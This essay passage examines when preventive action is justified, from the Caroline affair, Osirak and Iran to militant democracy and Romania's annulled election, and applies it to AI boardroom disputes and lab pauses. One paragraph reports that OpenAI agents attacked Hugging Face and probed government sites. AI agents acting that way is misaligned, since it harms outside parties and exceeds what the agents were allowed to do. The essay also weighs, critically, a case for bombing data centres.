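In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017) records that he also wanted proof that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lawyers dispute whether a letter about one incident could create a general rule, but they still use Webster's words when discussing force against an attack that has not begun.

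Hardly any planned act could literally meet this standard, because someone with time to plan a surprise has time to deliberate. Sutskever had time to compile 52 pages about Altman, and the trustees have until Tuesday. The United Nations Charter looks even stricter, since it allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this wording forbids striking an army that is about to attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that it is uncontroversial that the Charter forbids preventive war.

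In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer allows somewhat more. He accepts a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Boasts and insults don't qualify, and neither does the ordinary build-up of an arms race unless it breaks an agreed limit. By analogy, a laboratory that buys more chips isn't yet a sufficient threat, but it might be if it had agreed not to buy them.

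Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel struck first, on 5 June. Walzer considers the strike clearly legitimate, although he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting. Egypt could keep its professional soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long. Diplomacy seemed only to isolate Israel further.

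The trustees may meet the condition about waiting, but they have no evidence of intent or preparation. The chair's charm may enable her to manipulate their colleague, but it isn't evidence that she plans to, and she may be taking the trip for ordinary reasons. An email in which she planned to show their colleague doctored test results would provide that evidence. The Market Basket directors came closer to meeting Walzer's test because they had reports of a planned walkout.

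Walzer also observes that a state probably has to fight sooner than an individual in a settled society would, because it has no police to call. A board can usually go to court, so it should have to wait longer than Israel did, unless the trustees would lose their majority before the court could act.

### What the rival has done

McMahan lists three conditions under which many people would accept a preventive war. There must be compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, a defence that works now but would work much worse later, and no effective peaceful alternative. These conditions are close to premises 2, 1 and 3 respectively, and none of them refers to anything the target has done.

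That might not matter if an attack in progress were important only as evidence of the harm to come, since other evidence could then be just as good. McMahan supports this view with an example he calls the Paralysis Case. In a week you will be temporarily paralysed, and an enemy tells you that he will kill you then. You find a diary with his detailed plans and go to the police, but he used to be a psychiatrist and persuades them that you are deluded. If you have no other way to survive, McMahan thinks you may kill him now. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* similarly gives more weight to how certain the wrong is than to how soon it will happen.

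The Paralysis Case resembles the situation in premise 4, because a persuasive enemy has corrupted the outside check. But the enemy has announced his intention and written down his plans, and the victim has already tried the police. The trustees can't say that the chair has done either of those things, or that they have already sought outside help.

McMahan then imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. The evidence that he will kill is stronger than it is for most people who plan a murder. Some people would reluctantly lock him up for life. McMahan thinks that even if they were justified, they would wrong the child and owe him compensation, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. The enemy with the diary, by contrast, has planned a murder and so made himself liable to attack, meaning that he has lost his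 right not to be attacked.

An earlier offence can also make a person liable, but only if it is connected to the later threat. McMahan's example is a violent man who holds his wife captive and may kill her later. Merely cheating on his taxes would not have made him liable. By the same reasoning, lying to a board about safety would count against a chief executive who might escape its control, because the lies would help him escape. A rumour about why he left an earlier job would count for much less.

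In a later essay, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan goes further and argues that even seriously considering a murder can make someone liable, because it puts an innocent person at risk. He admits that nobody can detect a thought with no outward sign. War raises a larger problem, since a preventive attack usually kills soldiers who may know nothing about their leaders' plans. Only the need to prevent a much greater harm could justify killing them. McMahan thinks that once we discount such harms for uncertainty, only "near-apocalyptic" ones would be large enough.

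A danger as great as human extinction can justify harming innocent people only if the actor has good evidence that the attack would reduce it. Someone who fears extinction could argue for bombing a data centre even if it killed 100 people, provided it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can estimate the effect of a bombing that precisely. It might start a war or a more secretive race, and so raise the chance of extinction by just as much.

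### Rules that others will also use

An act may be right in a particular case even if generally permitting such acts would be harmful. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq noticed that much of the American argument for it would have entitled other states to attack the United States, which also had weapons of mass destruction and made threats. People in most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and that their own are just. McMahan therefore expects states to misapply even a well-written rule.

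The philosopher David Luban thinks the main purpose of the rule against using force first is to prevent wars, and that a general permission to strike at distant threats would make wars too frequent and routine. But he would make an exception, under certain conditions, for serious threats from rogue states. Shue (2005) reads this as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy, and asks whether that policy makes the world safer or more dangerous.

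Luban's exception would be hard to apply to AI. Almost everyone who wants to act first already thinks the rival is reckless, so a rule that allowed action only against reckless rivals would restrain almost nobody. The rule would need a test that an outsider could use, such as whether a company refuses inspections that its competitors accept.

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, try to deter the misuse of preventive force by holding states accountable. A state that wanted to strike would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council. It would also agree beforehand to an impartial review after the strike. If the review found its claims inaccurate or its force disproportionate, it would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed a justified action could also face sanctions. A state that failed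 to persuade the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. It might also have to put money in escrow before acting, so that it could not refuse to pay compensation.

The trustees could copy this on a small scale. They could show their case in confidence to a retired judge, then leave signed letters of resignation with her that take effect if a later review finds the case unreasonable. Suppose losing his seat would harm a trustee four times as much as the dismissal would benefit him. If he cared only about himself, he would vote for the dismissal only if he thought the review had less than a 25% chance of going against him. The letters would discourage bluffing but would do little to stop a trustee who was sincerely overconfident, so the trustees would also need the judge's opinion before they voted.

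If a state takes a case to the Security Council, its rival will almost certainly hear about it and may use the time to prepare. A judge can keep a case secret more easily than the Council can. Whoever reviews the action afterwards also has to consider what was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

### Acts without violence

A chief executive has no right to keep her job forever in the way that she has a right not to be killed. Her contract normally lets the board replace her, and money can make up for much of what she loses. The board may therefore dismiss her even if she has done nothing wrong, simply because it thinks someone else would do better. The requirement that a threat be imminent is also weaker here, because directors are supposed to look ahead and would be negligent if they waited until a dangerous product had hurt somebody.

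Some of the stricter conditions apply again when the action involves secrecy or deception. When the chair took the job, she accepted the risk of being dismissed, but not of being lied to by her colleagues. To justify lying, the trustees would need to point to something she had done. Hacking a competitor needs an even stronger justification, because the competitor never gave the hacker any power over it. If sabotage might injure people, almost all the conditions for using force apply.

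Even a peaceful act has to be proportionate and have a reasonable chance of success, partly because it can hurt people other than the rival. Employees who lose their savings when a boardroom dispute destroys their company are in some ways like soldiers who knew nothing about the war plans. A board doesn't need to try every alternative before an ordinary dismissal, but if a dismissal might destroy the company, the board should at least try the easy ones.

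### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and that Israel believed was part of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material, so Israel had a deadline for acting. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the strike was legitimate. Iraq was officially at war with Israel, and a government newspaper in Baghdad had said that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". He also writes that nobody was hurt, although histories usually count ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian among the dead.

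The raid destroyed its target, but Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that it could be considered a strategic failure for Israel's longer-term security. The best evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Osirak*, in which the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the nuclear programme. She concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

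Israel had some reason to fear Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq meant to use the reactor to gain the know-how it would need if it later acquired one better suited to producing plutonium. But the programme was "basically drifting" before the raid, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. It might have become more focused even without the attack, so nobody knows whether Iraq would still have come as close to a bomb as it did. Still, the attack led Iraq to replace a reactor under international monitoring with a secret programme that had a clear purpose.

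McMahan takes Iraq's missile attacks on Israeli cities in 1991 as confirmation that Israel had been right to fear Iraq. The attacks do show hostility, but they came ten years after Israel had bombed Iraq, so they are weaker evidence of what Iraq would have done if Israel had left it alone.

The Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that already knows how to make nuclear material can rebuild faster, and an attack may convince its leaders that they need a bomb for protection. This hypothesis is based on very few cases. The 2011 brief counts arguably only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure: the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and the Israeli strikes on Osirak and on a suspected reactor site in Syria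 in 2007. Leading AI laboratories resemble the more advanced states, because their researchers would still know how to build the same systems after a strike destroyed their chips.

The brief also warns that a strike alone rarely solves the problem. Iran, Iraq and Libya had all at some point offered to trade nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States, and bombing can make such a bargain harder to reach.

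### Iran since June 2025

In 2011 the brief warned that attacking Iran, one of the advanced states it referred to, could speed up Iran's acquisition of a bomb. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign, destroying or badly damaging enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

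The rest of the world now knows far less about Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the strikes, but they have not returned to the bombed sites since. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, it might be enough for up to ten weapons.

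Inspectors have also never seen the underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran may have planned the plant before the strikes, so its existence doesn't prove the bombing drove the programme underground.

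A second war began on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after the first strikes. It also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting eased in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear work. Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until its conditions are met and the war is definitively over. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran on 19 November to let inspectors return. Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, the level needed for a bomb, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

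It is too early to say whether the strikes left Iran further from a bomb. They destroyed equipment that Iran does not seem to have replaced, and the reports do not establish that it is building a weapon. But the attackers lost regular information about a large stock of uranium and gained a delay whose length nobody can measure. They also returned to war within a year, which is poor evidence for premise 5.

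The strikes may have weakened the inspections. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran has accused its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a state that expects inspections to lead to bombing has a reason to keep inspectors out. An actor who strikes because outside checks seem unreliable may therefore make those checks less reliable in future.

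### What a board could try first

OpenAI's directors had several alternatives to dismissing Altman immediately. The comparison below assumes that the four directors would have stayed together long enough to try each alternative.

| Option | Would it have removed the danger? | Would it have alerted Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the three vacant seats | It would have protected the majority, but left him in charge of the company | Yes, but perhaps only once the new directors were in place |
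| Call a full meeting, hear him and then vote | About as well as the surprise dismissal | Yes, hours or days before the vote |
| Commission an outside inquiry | Only if the board acted on the findings | Yes, once interviews began |
| Demand changes by a deadline | Only if he complied and the board could check | Yes, at once |

Filling the seats looks like the best first step if the directors mainly feared losing their majority. They had four votes out of six, so they would have lost it if one of them changed sides. Adding three independent directors who sided with them would have given them seven votes out of nine, and it would then have taken three defections to lose the majority. Agreeing on three people may have been difficult, and Altman might have treated the appointments as a hostile act while he still ran the company. But he could not have undone them by winning over Sutskever alone.

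A full meeting would have sacrificed much less secrecy than it seems. The four could have called it at short notice, told Altman and Brockman what they were considering, heard their response and voted the same day. They might have feared that Altman would win over one of them. But Sutskever changed sides within days, so learning in the meeting that his support was fragile would have spared the company a crisis.

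An inquiry takes more time. WilmerHale's review did not finish until March 2024, and Altman could have used a similar period to build support. The directors could have suspended him during the inquiry, as the Market Basket directors did with their chief executive, but a suspension might have provoked the same staff revolt. An inquiry would still have given employees more than an unexplained accusation. That might have helped the directors more than surprise, because Altman's power turned out to come from the support of employees and Microsoft.

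The directors could have tested whether Altman would accept oversight by setting a deadline for him to meet two demands: notice of every product launch and direct access to the managers below him. He might have agreed and then evaded the new rules, so they would have needed someone inside the company to tell them if he did. It would also have been safer to fill the vacant board seats first, because he would then have had less chance of changing the board before the deadline.

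An actor who compares acting first with only one alternative at a time will underestimate what patience can achieve. Suppose each mild step has a 30% chance of removing the danger and a 20% chance of alerting the rival so badly that nothing else will work. Otherwise it changes nothing. If the trustees try three such steps and then fall back on a surprise vote that works 60% of the time, their overall chance of success is

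$$0.3(1 + 0.5 + 0.5^2) + 0.5^3 \times 0.6 = 60\%.$$

Calling the surprise vote at once would give them the same chance, but this way they would need that vote only one time in eight. If each step has a 40% chance of disastrously alerting the rival, the overall chance of success falls to about 43%. The case against trying milder steps first therefore depends on a fairly high risk of alerting the rival, which the trustees should estimate separately for each step. Asking a judge for advice is much less likely to alert the chair than sending her an ultimatum.

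### Pauses and outside evaluators

A company that fears the race to build powerful AI can stop its own work without attacking or deceiving anyone. This removes the danger from its own next system, but its competitors can continue. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

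One reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while it is level with a careless one, the careless one takes the lead. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. The rule makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A promise to stop if the other company stops would avoid this problem, but each company would need a way to check on the other.

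Companies still pause on their own when something goes wrong. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused the training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Both pauses followed failures that OpenAI had already seen in its own systems and had commercial reasons to fix, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for long because of a danger it had only forecast.

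That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). His response is some evidence against the idea that rivals will never match a cooperative step, though a company gives up much less by promising to admit evaluators than by promising to stop training.

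Agreeing on the pace itself was harder. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. On 29 September six technology companies, including Meta, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and unenforceable in court. By early October the companies had promised more outside scrutiny but had not made a binding agreement about when they would all stop.

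Evaluators could make such an agreement much safer to join. Suppose two companies agree to pause for a year and one secretly resumes training. If an evaluator notices within a month and can tell the other company, the honest company falls only about a month behind. Without an evaluator, it might fall a full year behind. This works only if evaluators can see the relevant computers and the company they are checking cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

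The companies would also need to trust the evaluators with what they see. If a report might reach a competitor, or a government that was considering sabotage, a company would have much the same reason as Iran to refuse inspection. The agreement could let evaluators report only whether each company was staying within the agreed limit, and keep the details of its systems confidential unless there was an immediate danger to the public.

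## Legal power, legitimacy and defending institutions from capture

An evaluator can keep a pause in place only if both companies accept its findings, including the ones they dislike. An actor who moves first also needs other people to accept the decision, but usually hasn't asked them. Premise 6 includes harm to legitimacy among the downsides of moving first. The extent of that harm depends on what kind of authority the actor already has.

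### Three kinds of authority

Legal power to make a decision comes from the rules. Legitimacy is accepted authority, and it comes from the people the decision affects. Someone has a moral right to make a decision if making it would wrong nobody, regardless of the rules or what others think. The three usually go together, but each can occur alone.

If three trustees dismissed an honest chair to give her job to a friend, they would have only legal power. The rules would allow the decision, but the staff would rightly reject it. If a popular manager is fairly dismissed but keeps giving orders, and the team keeps following them, the manager has only accepted authority. An engineer who sees gas leaking and shuts down a plant, against orders and despite protests from everyone there, has only a moral right to do so.

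People can easily mistake evidence of one kind of authority for evidence of another. The revolt at OpenAI showed that the staff would follow Altman, but not that he ought to run the company, since people can accept an authority because it has charmed them or because their savings depend on it. The directors made the opposite mistake when they acted as if their legal power guaranteed that the staff would comply.

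### What an actor loses without legitimacy

A board can do very little by itself, because nearly every order depends on people who could refuse it, and they obey partly because they expect others to. An act can therefore fail even if most people would have tolerated it. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, each of whom will stay only if at least 80 do. If 25 leave in protest at a dismissal, only 75 remain, so they will leave too, although they didn't object to it.

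The other harm remains even if the act succeeds. If Tuesday's vote goes smoothly and the company tests its system properly, the trustees may still have wronged people who had a claim to be heard. The company's donors probably have no such claim about who chairs the board, but the chair herself has a fairly strong one. More people have a claim as the act reaches further. A company that shut down every other AI project would be deciding for billions of people who never appointed it.

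The trustees could reply that the chair isn't asking anyone either, since releasing an untested system would impose a risk on strangers without their consent. This is a good reply, and it means the comparison in premise 6 should count the wrong of giving people no say on both sides. But the two sides don't simply cancel out, because the actor is certain to impose on people and the rival is only predicted to. The actor can also make its own imposition smaller, for example by letting an independent body reverse the decision afterwards.

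### Militant democracy

The best precedent for acting early against someone who may seize control comes from constitutional law. Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany lawfully in January 1933, and within two months parliament had given his government the power to make laws without it. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, concluded that democracies had been too scrupulous about their enemies. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) warned that fascism, in one form or another, already covered more areas and peoples than constitutional government did. He called for "militant democracy", in which the state restricts those who would use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. He was willing to let the state ban parties and their militias, limit speech and assembly, and set up a political police.

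His reasoning resembles the first three premises: an antidemocratic party is easiest to stop before it governs, it would use power much worse than its opponents would, and its promises to respect the constitution are worthless. The sequel, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, opens with examples of what such measures could achieve. The first is Finland, which banned the far-right Lapua Movement in 1932 after an armed rebellion, using a law that the movement itself had demanded for use against communists. The ban worked, but the case also shows that whoever is in power can use such a law.

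Under militant democracy, unlike in a surprise move, legislators pass the law openly and in advance, so a party can know what would get it banned, and someone other than its accusers decides the case. Schupmann, a political theorist, identifies three defining features of the doctrine: restrictions on political rights, parts of the constitution that nobody may amend, and a constitutional court with final authority. The trustees have no equivalent of that court.

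The philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea its most famous form in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant will destroy it and tolerance with it. People who quote this "paradox of tolerance" often leave out his qualification that suppressing intolerant ideas would be very unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He wanted to keep the right to use force against people who refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments on the grounds that they are deceptive, and teach them to answer with fists or pistols.

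When two trustees tell the third not to listen to the chair because she is deceptive, they are doing one of the things Popper took as a sign of danger, though they aren't using violence.

John Rawls set a narrower test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others deny it freedom, because it would do the same to them. But others may still restrict the sect only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that they, and free institutions, are in danger. By this reasoning, a chief executive who was willing to ambush the board has little right to complain about being ambushed, but the board still needs evidence of a danger.

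In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the political theorist Alexander Kirshner defends a limited form of militant democracy, though he is sometimes read as a critic of it. He argues that even people who hate democracy have a legitimate interest in taking part in it. A ban is therefore morally regrettable even when it is justified, and the state should intervene only when they threaten other people's ability to take part. He also worries that governments will misuse these powers against ordinary opponents.

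History gives some support to that worry. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by Udi Greenberg, who argues that the doctrine influenced the American government during the Second World War, when the government put Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin American citizens in preventive detention. Croce objects in *Democracy constrained or militant* (2024) that the doctrine is a form of conservatism that can harm the democracy it is meant to protect. An AI company that could expel anyone who "threatened safety" might have the same problem, because some of the people it expelled would be critics who wanted to make it safer.

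The doctrine is also poorly suited to a rival who moves slowly. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn that techniques that worked in the past may not stop a democracy from dying by "a thousand cuts". A chief executive can weaken a board's control in a similar way by filling one vacancy with a friend, then changing who reports to whom, then delaying an audit. Because none of these steps would justify a drastic response, routine rules that make each one harder would serve the directors better than an emergency power.

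### Germany and the party that was too weak to ban

In 2013 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) explains that an earlier attempt had failed mainly because the domestic intelligence service had informants high in the party. If some of a party's leaders work for the state, it is hard to tell how much of the party's behaviour is its own. This time the authorities withdrew their informants from the leadership before announcing the case.

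On 17 January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD). *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) sets out the court's reasons. The judges found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans, that it worked systematically towards this, and that it resembled the Nazi party. But a ban also required "specific and weighty indications" that the party might succeed, and they found none. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament. In over fifty years it had never established itself permanently in a state parliament, and no other party there would form a coalition with it. The judges left its acts of intimidation to the police and the criminal courts.

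This was a change from 1956, when the same court banned the Communist Party and held that a party could be banned even if it had little chance of success. The new test is still much looser than a requirement of imminence, because a party can meet it before it poses any specific danger. The judges also said that the constitution did not allow a separate proportionality test. Asking whether the party could succeed partly serves the same purpose, since it protects parties that are merely repellent from being banned. In the headnotes to its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the court called a ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one".

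But a party with good prospects may already be too strong to ban. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, when a court could easily have found them too weak to matter. In July 1932 they won 37%. A ban at that point would have outlawed the party those voters chose, and the government would have had to enforce it against hundreds of thousands of storm troopers.

A hypothetical example shows why neither early nor late bans solve the problem. Suppose a country has twenty tiny extremist parties, one of which would eventually take power. Banning all twenty now would prevent that, but would also suppress nineteen harmless parties. If the state instead bans only parties that reach 15% of the vote, perhaps two will get there, including the dangerous one, so it would suppress just one harmless party. But if a ban on a party that size works only half the time, waiting also halves the chance of stopping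 the dangerous party.

Premise 1 favours acting as early as possible, when the evidence for premise 2 is usually weakest. The German test requires evidence of both aims and prospects. The NPD had the aims but lacked the prospects. In the trustees' case, the chair could plausibly gain a majority, but they haven't shown that she would do anything terrible with it.

Milder measures ease the dilemma. After the ruling, Germany changed its constitution so that the court could cut off state funding to a party with anti-constitutional aims even if the party had little chance of achieving them. In 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. If that turns out to be a mistake, the party still exists and can get its funding back. A board without enough evidence to justify dismissing a chief executive could likewise restrict his power to approve releases.

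### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put at around 5%, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. He was due to face the second-placed candidate, Elena Lasconi, in a run-off on 8 December, which he could have won. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified a set of intelligence notes. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the entire election on its own initiative.

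Romania's intelligence services claimed that the country was the target of an "aggressive Russian hybrid operation", according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports their claim that 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu suddenly became active weeks before the vote. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists other preliminary evidence, including coordinated accounts that produced fake engagement and influencers who did not disclose that their campaign was political advertising. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, adds from the ruling itself that Georgescu's online promotion lacked the labels that electoral law requires and that he had declared that his campaign cost nothing.

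The judges could check the missing labels and the declared budget themselves, but they were less able to check who had organised the campaign. According to Historia, Marian Enache, then the court's president, said that official documents carry a presumption of truth, that the court cannot challenge the facts that state agencies find, and that it need not share them with the candidates. The court could decide only whether those facts were serious enough. It therefore judged the law independently but relied on state agencies for the most disputed facts.

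Stronger evidence of interference emerged later. Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania’s annulled election* (2026) cites a September 2025 report by prosecutors that described a network linked to Russia, with more than 2,000 Facebook pages and copies of trusted news sites. The network built an audience over time and then steered it towards Georgescu. But neither the prosecutors nor the court showed how many votes this changed.

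Whether the interference could have changed the outcome depends on which part of the outcome is meant. Georgescu finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. If the voters he gained through manipulation would otherwise have stayed at home, they would have to make up about a sixth of his total to explain why he reached the run-off. But Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes, according to *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026), a Romanian chronology, so a campaign that drew a few thousand people away from Ciolacu could have decided who came second. It is easy to believe that the interference affected second place, but what alarmed people was the possibility that it had put Georgescu in the run-off.

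Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart* reports that Ciolacu called the annulment "the only correct solution". The annulment also cancelled his own narrow defeat and kept Iohannis in office beyond the end of his term. Critics of militant democracy fear this kind of benefit to incumbents, though it doesn't show that either man acted in bad faith. Lasconi, who might have beaten Georgescu two days later, called the ruling "trampling on democracy", according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024).

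### What the Venice Commission asked for

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded with general guidance in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission says that annulment must be a last resort, and that irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome. It doesn't require proof that they did, which it considers too high a standard. A court that acts on its own initiative should hear the affected candidates and explain what evidence convinced it. The court must not rely solely on classified intelligence, which can serve only as context. Annulling the result must also do less harm than accepting it with its flaws, which is close to premise 6.

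Both sides in Romania have claimed the report's support. Simina Tănăsescu, who now heads the Constitutional Court, said in April 2026 that the Commission had backed the reasons for the annulment, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). The Romanian civil liberties group APADOR-CH reached the opposite conclusion in *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*. The Commission expressly declined to judge the case, so neither can cite the report as a verdict. But the critics seem closer to the truth on procedure, because the court relied heavily on intelligence notes that only became public two days before it ruled, and Enache's account of the court's duties leaves little room for candidates to contest the notes.

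Nobody outside Romania has reviewed the annulment itself. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had been unable to answer the accusations. The court found his complaint inadmissible in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), so it did not rule on whether the annulment was fair. Its main reason was that the right to free elections in the European Convention covers legislatures, and Romania's president is not part of one.

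### The rerun and public trust

In March 2025 the electoral bureau refused to register Georgescu for the new election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. PISM's *Romanian Political Scene Reacts to Annulled, Rescheduled Presidential Election* (2025) noted that the authorities had not yet provided clear evidence linking him to the Russian interference. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, still won just under 41% in the first round in May, before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan by 46.4% to 53.6%, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

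In October 2024 the court had already barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, and her supporters then backed Georgescu (Pieńkowski, 2024, *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election*). Iancu (2025), in *Constitutional Death Foretold*, traces the crisis back to that ruling, which he calls a "dubious flirtation" with militant democracy. Removing a leader may do little to address the reasons people followed him, and it may make them angrier.

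Still, the annulment achieved its aim, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Officials stopped the run-off at once, and Georgescu did not become president. Most Romanians disliked the decision but obeyed it. Romania Insider's *Two in three Romanians believe scrapping presidential elections was a bad decision* (2025) reports a December 2024 poll of 964 people in which 62% called the decision bad and 35% called it good. Only 48% said they would have voted for Georgescu in the run-off, so at least some of the disapproval came from people who did not support him. A state with police, courts and a civil service can survive such disapproval for a while, but a company often can't when its staff can leave for a competitor.

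It is harder to tell how much the annulment damaged trust. The Green European Journal cites polls in which trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% in July 2025 to about 28% in January 2026, and trust in parliament from 14.5% to just under 12%. But these polls began seven months after the annulment and covered a period of tax rises and austerity. International IDEA also notes that trust was already low before the crisis. In another January 2026 poll, Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician, at 36%, which at least shows that the annulment did not discredit him.

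The missing explanation probably made things worse. President Dan promised a full report on why the court annulled the election, but by 3 December 2026 he had changed or dropped his deadline at least six times, according to the Romanian chronology. Without the report, each camp has built its own version of events, as Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) describes. *The “Romanian Scenario” as a Security Risk* (Sandbu, 2026) traces how people have reused the annulment as a story of "stolen democracy" in disputes elsewhere in Europe.

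A criminal trial may provide some of the missing information. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* that in August 2026 the court cleared the way for Georgescu and 21 others to be tried for actions against the constitutional order. But the alleged plot dates from after the vote was annulled. Even a conviction would not show that the annulment was right, because Georgescu might never have turned to force if the run-off had gone ahead.

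### Safeguards when secrecy seems necessary

The two cases suggest four safeguards: an independent judge, published evidence, a proportionate and reversible measure, and a later review. An actor who needs surprise will say that some of these are impossible. How far that is true depends largely on whether the actor needs secrecy only until it acts or permanently.

| Safeguard | Germany, 2017 | Romania, 2024 | Secrecy only until the act | Permanent secrecy |
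|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Yes | On the law, much less on the facts | Possible, in confidence | Possible, but nobody can check the judge |
| Published evidence | Yes | In part | Possible soon afterwards | Impossible |
| Proportionate, reversible measure | The court refused a ban | A new election, but the first votes were lost | Often possible | Sometimes possible |
| Later review | Not needed, as there was no ban | No outside ruling on the annulment | Possible | Only by people the actor chooses |

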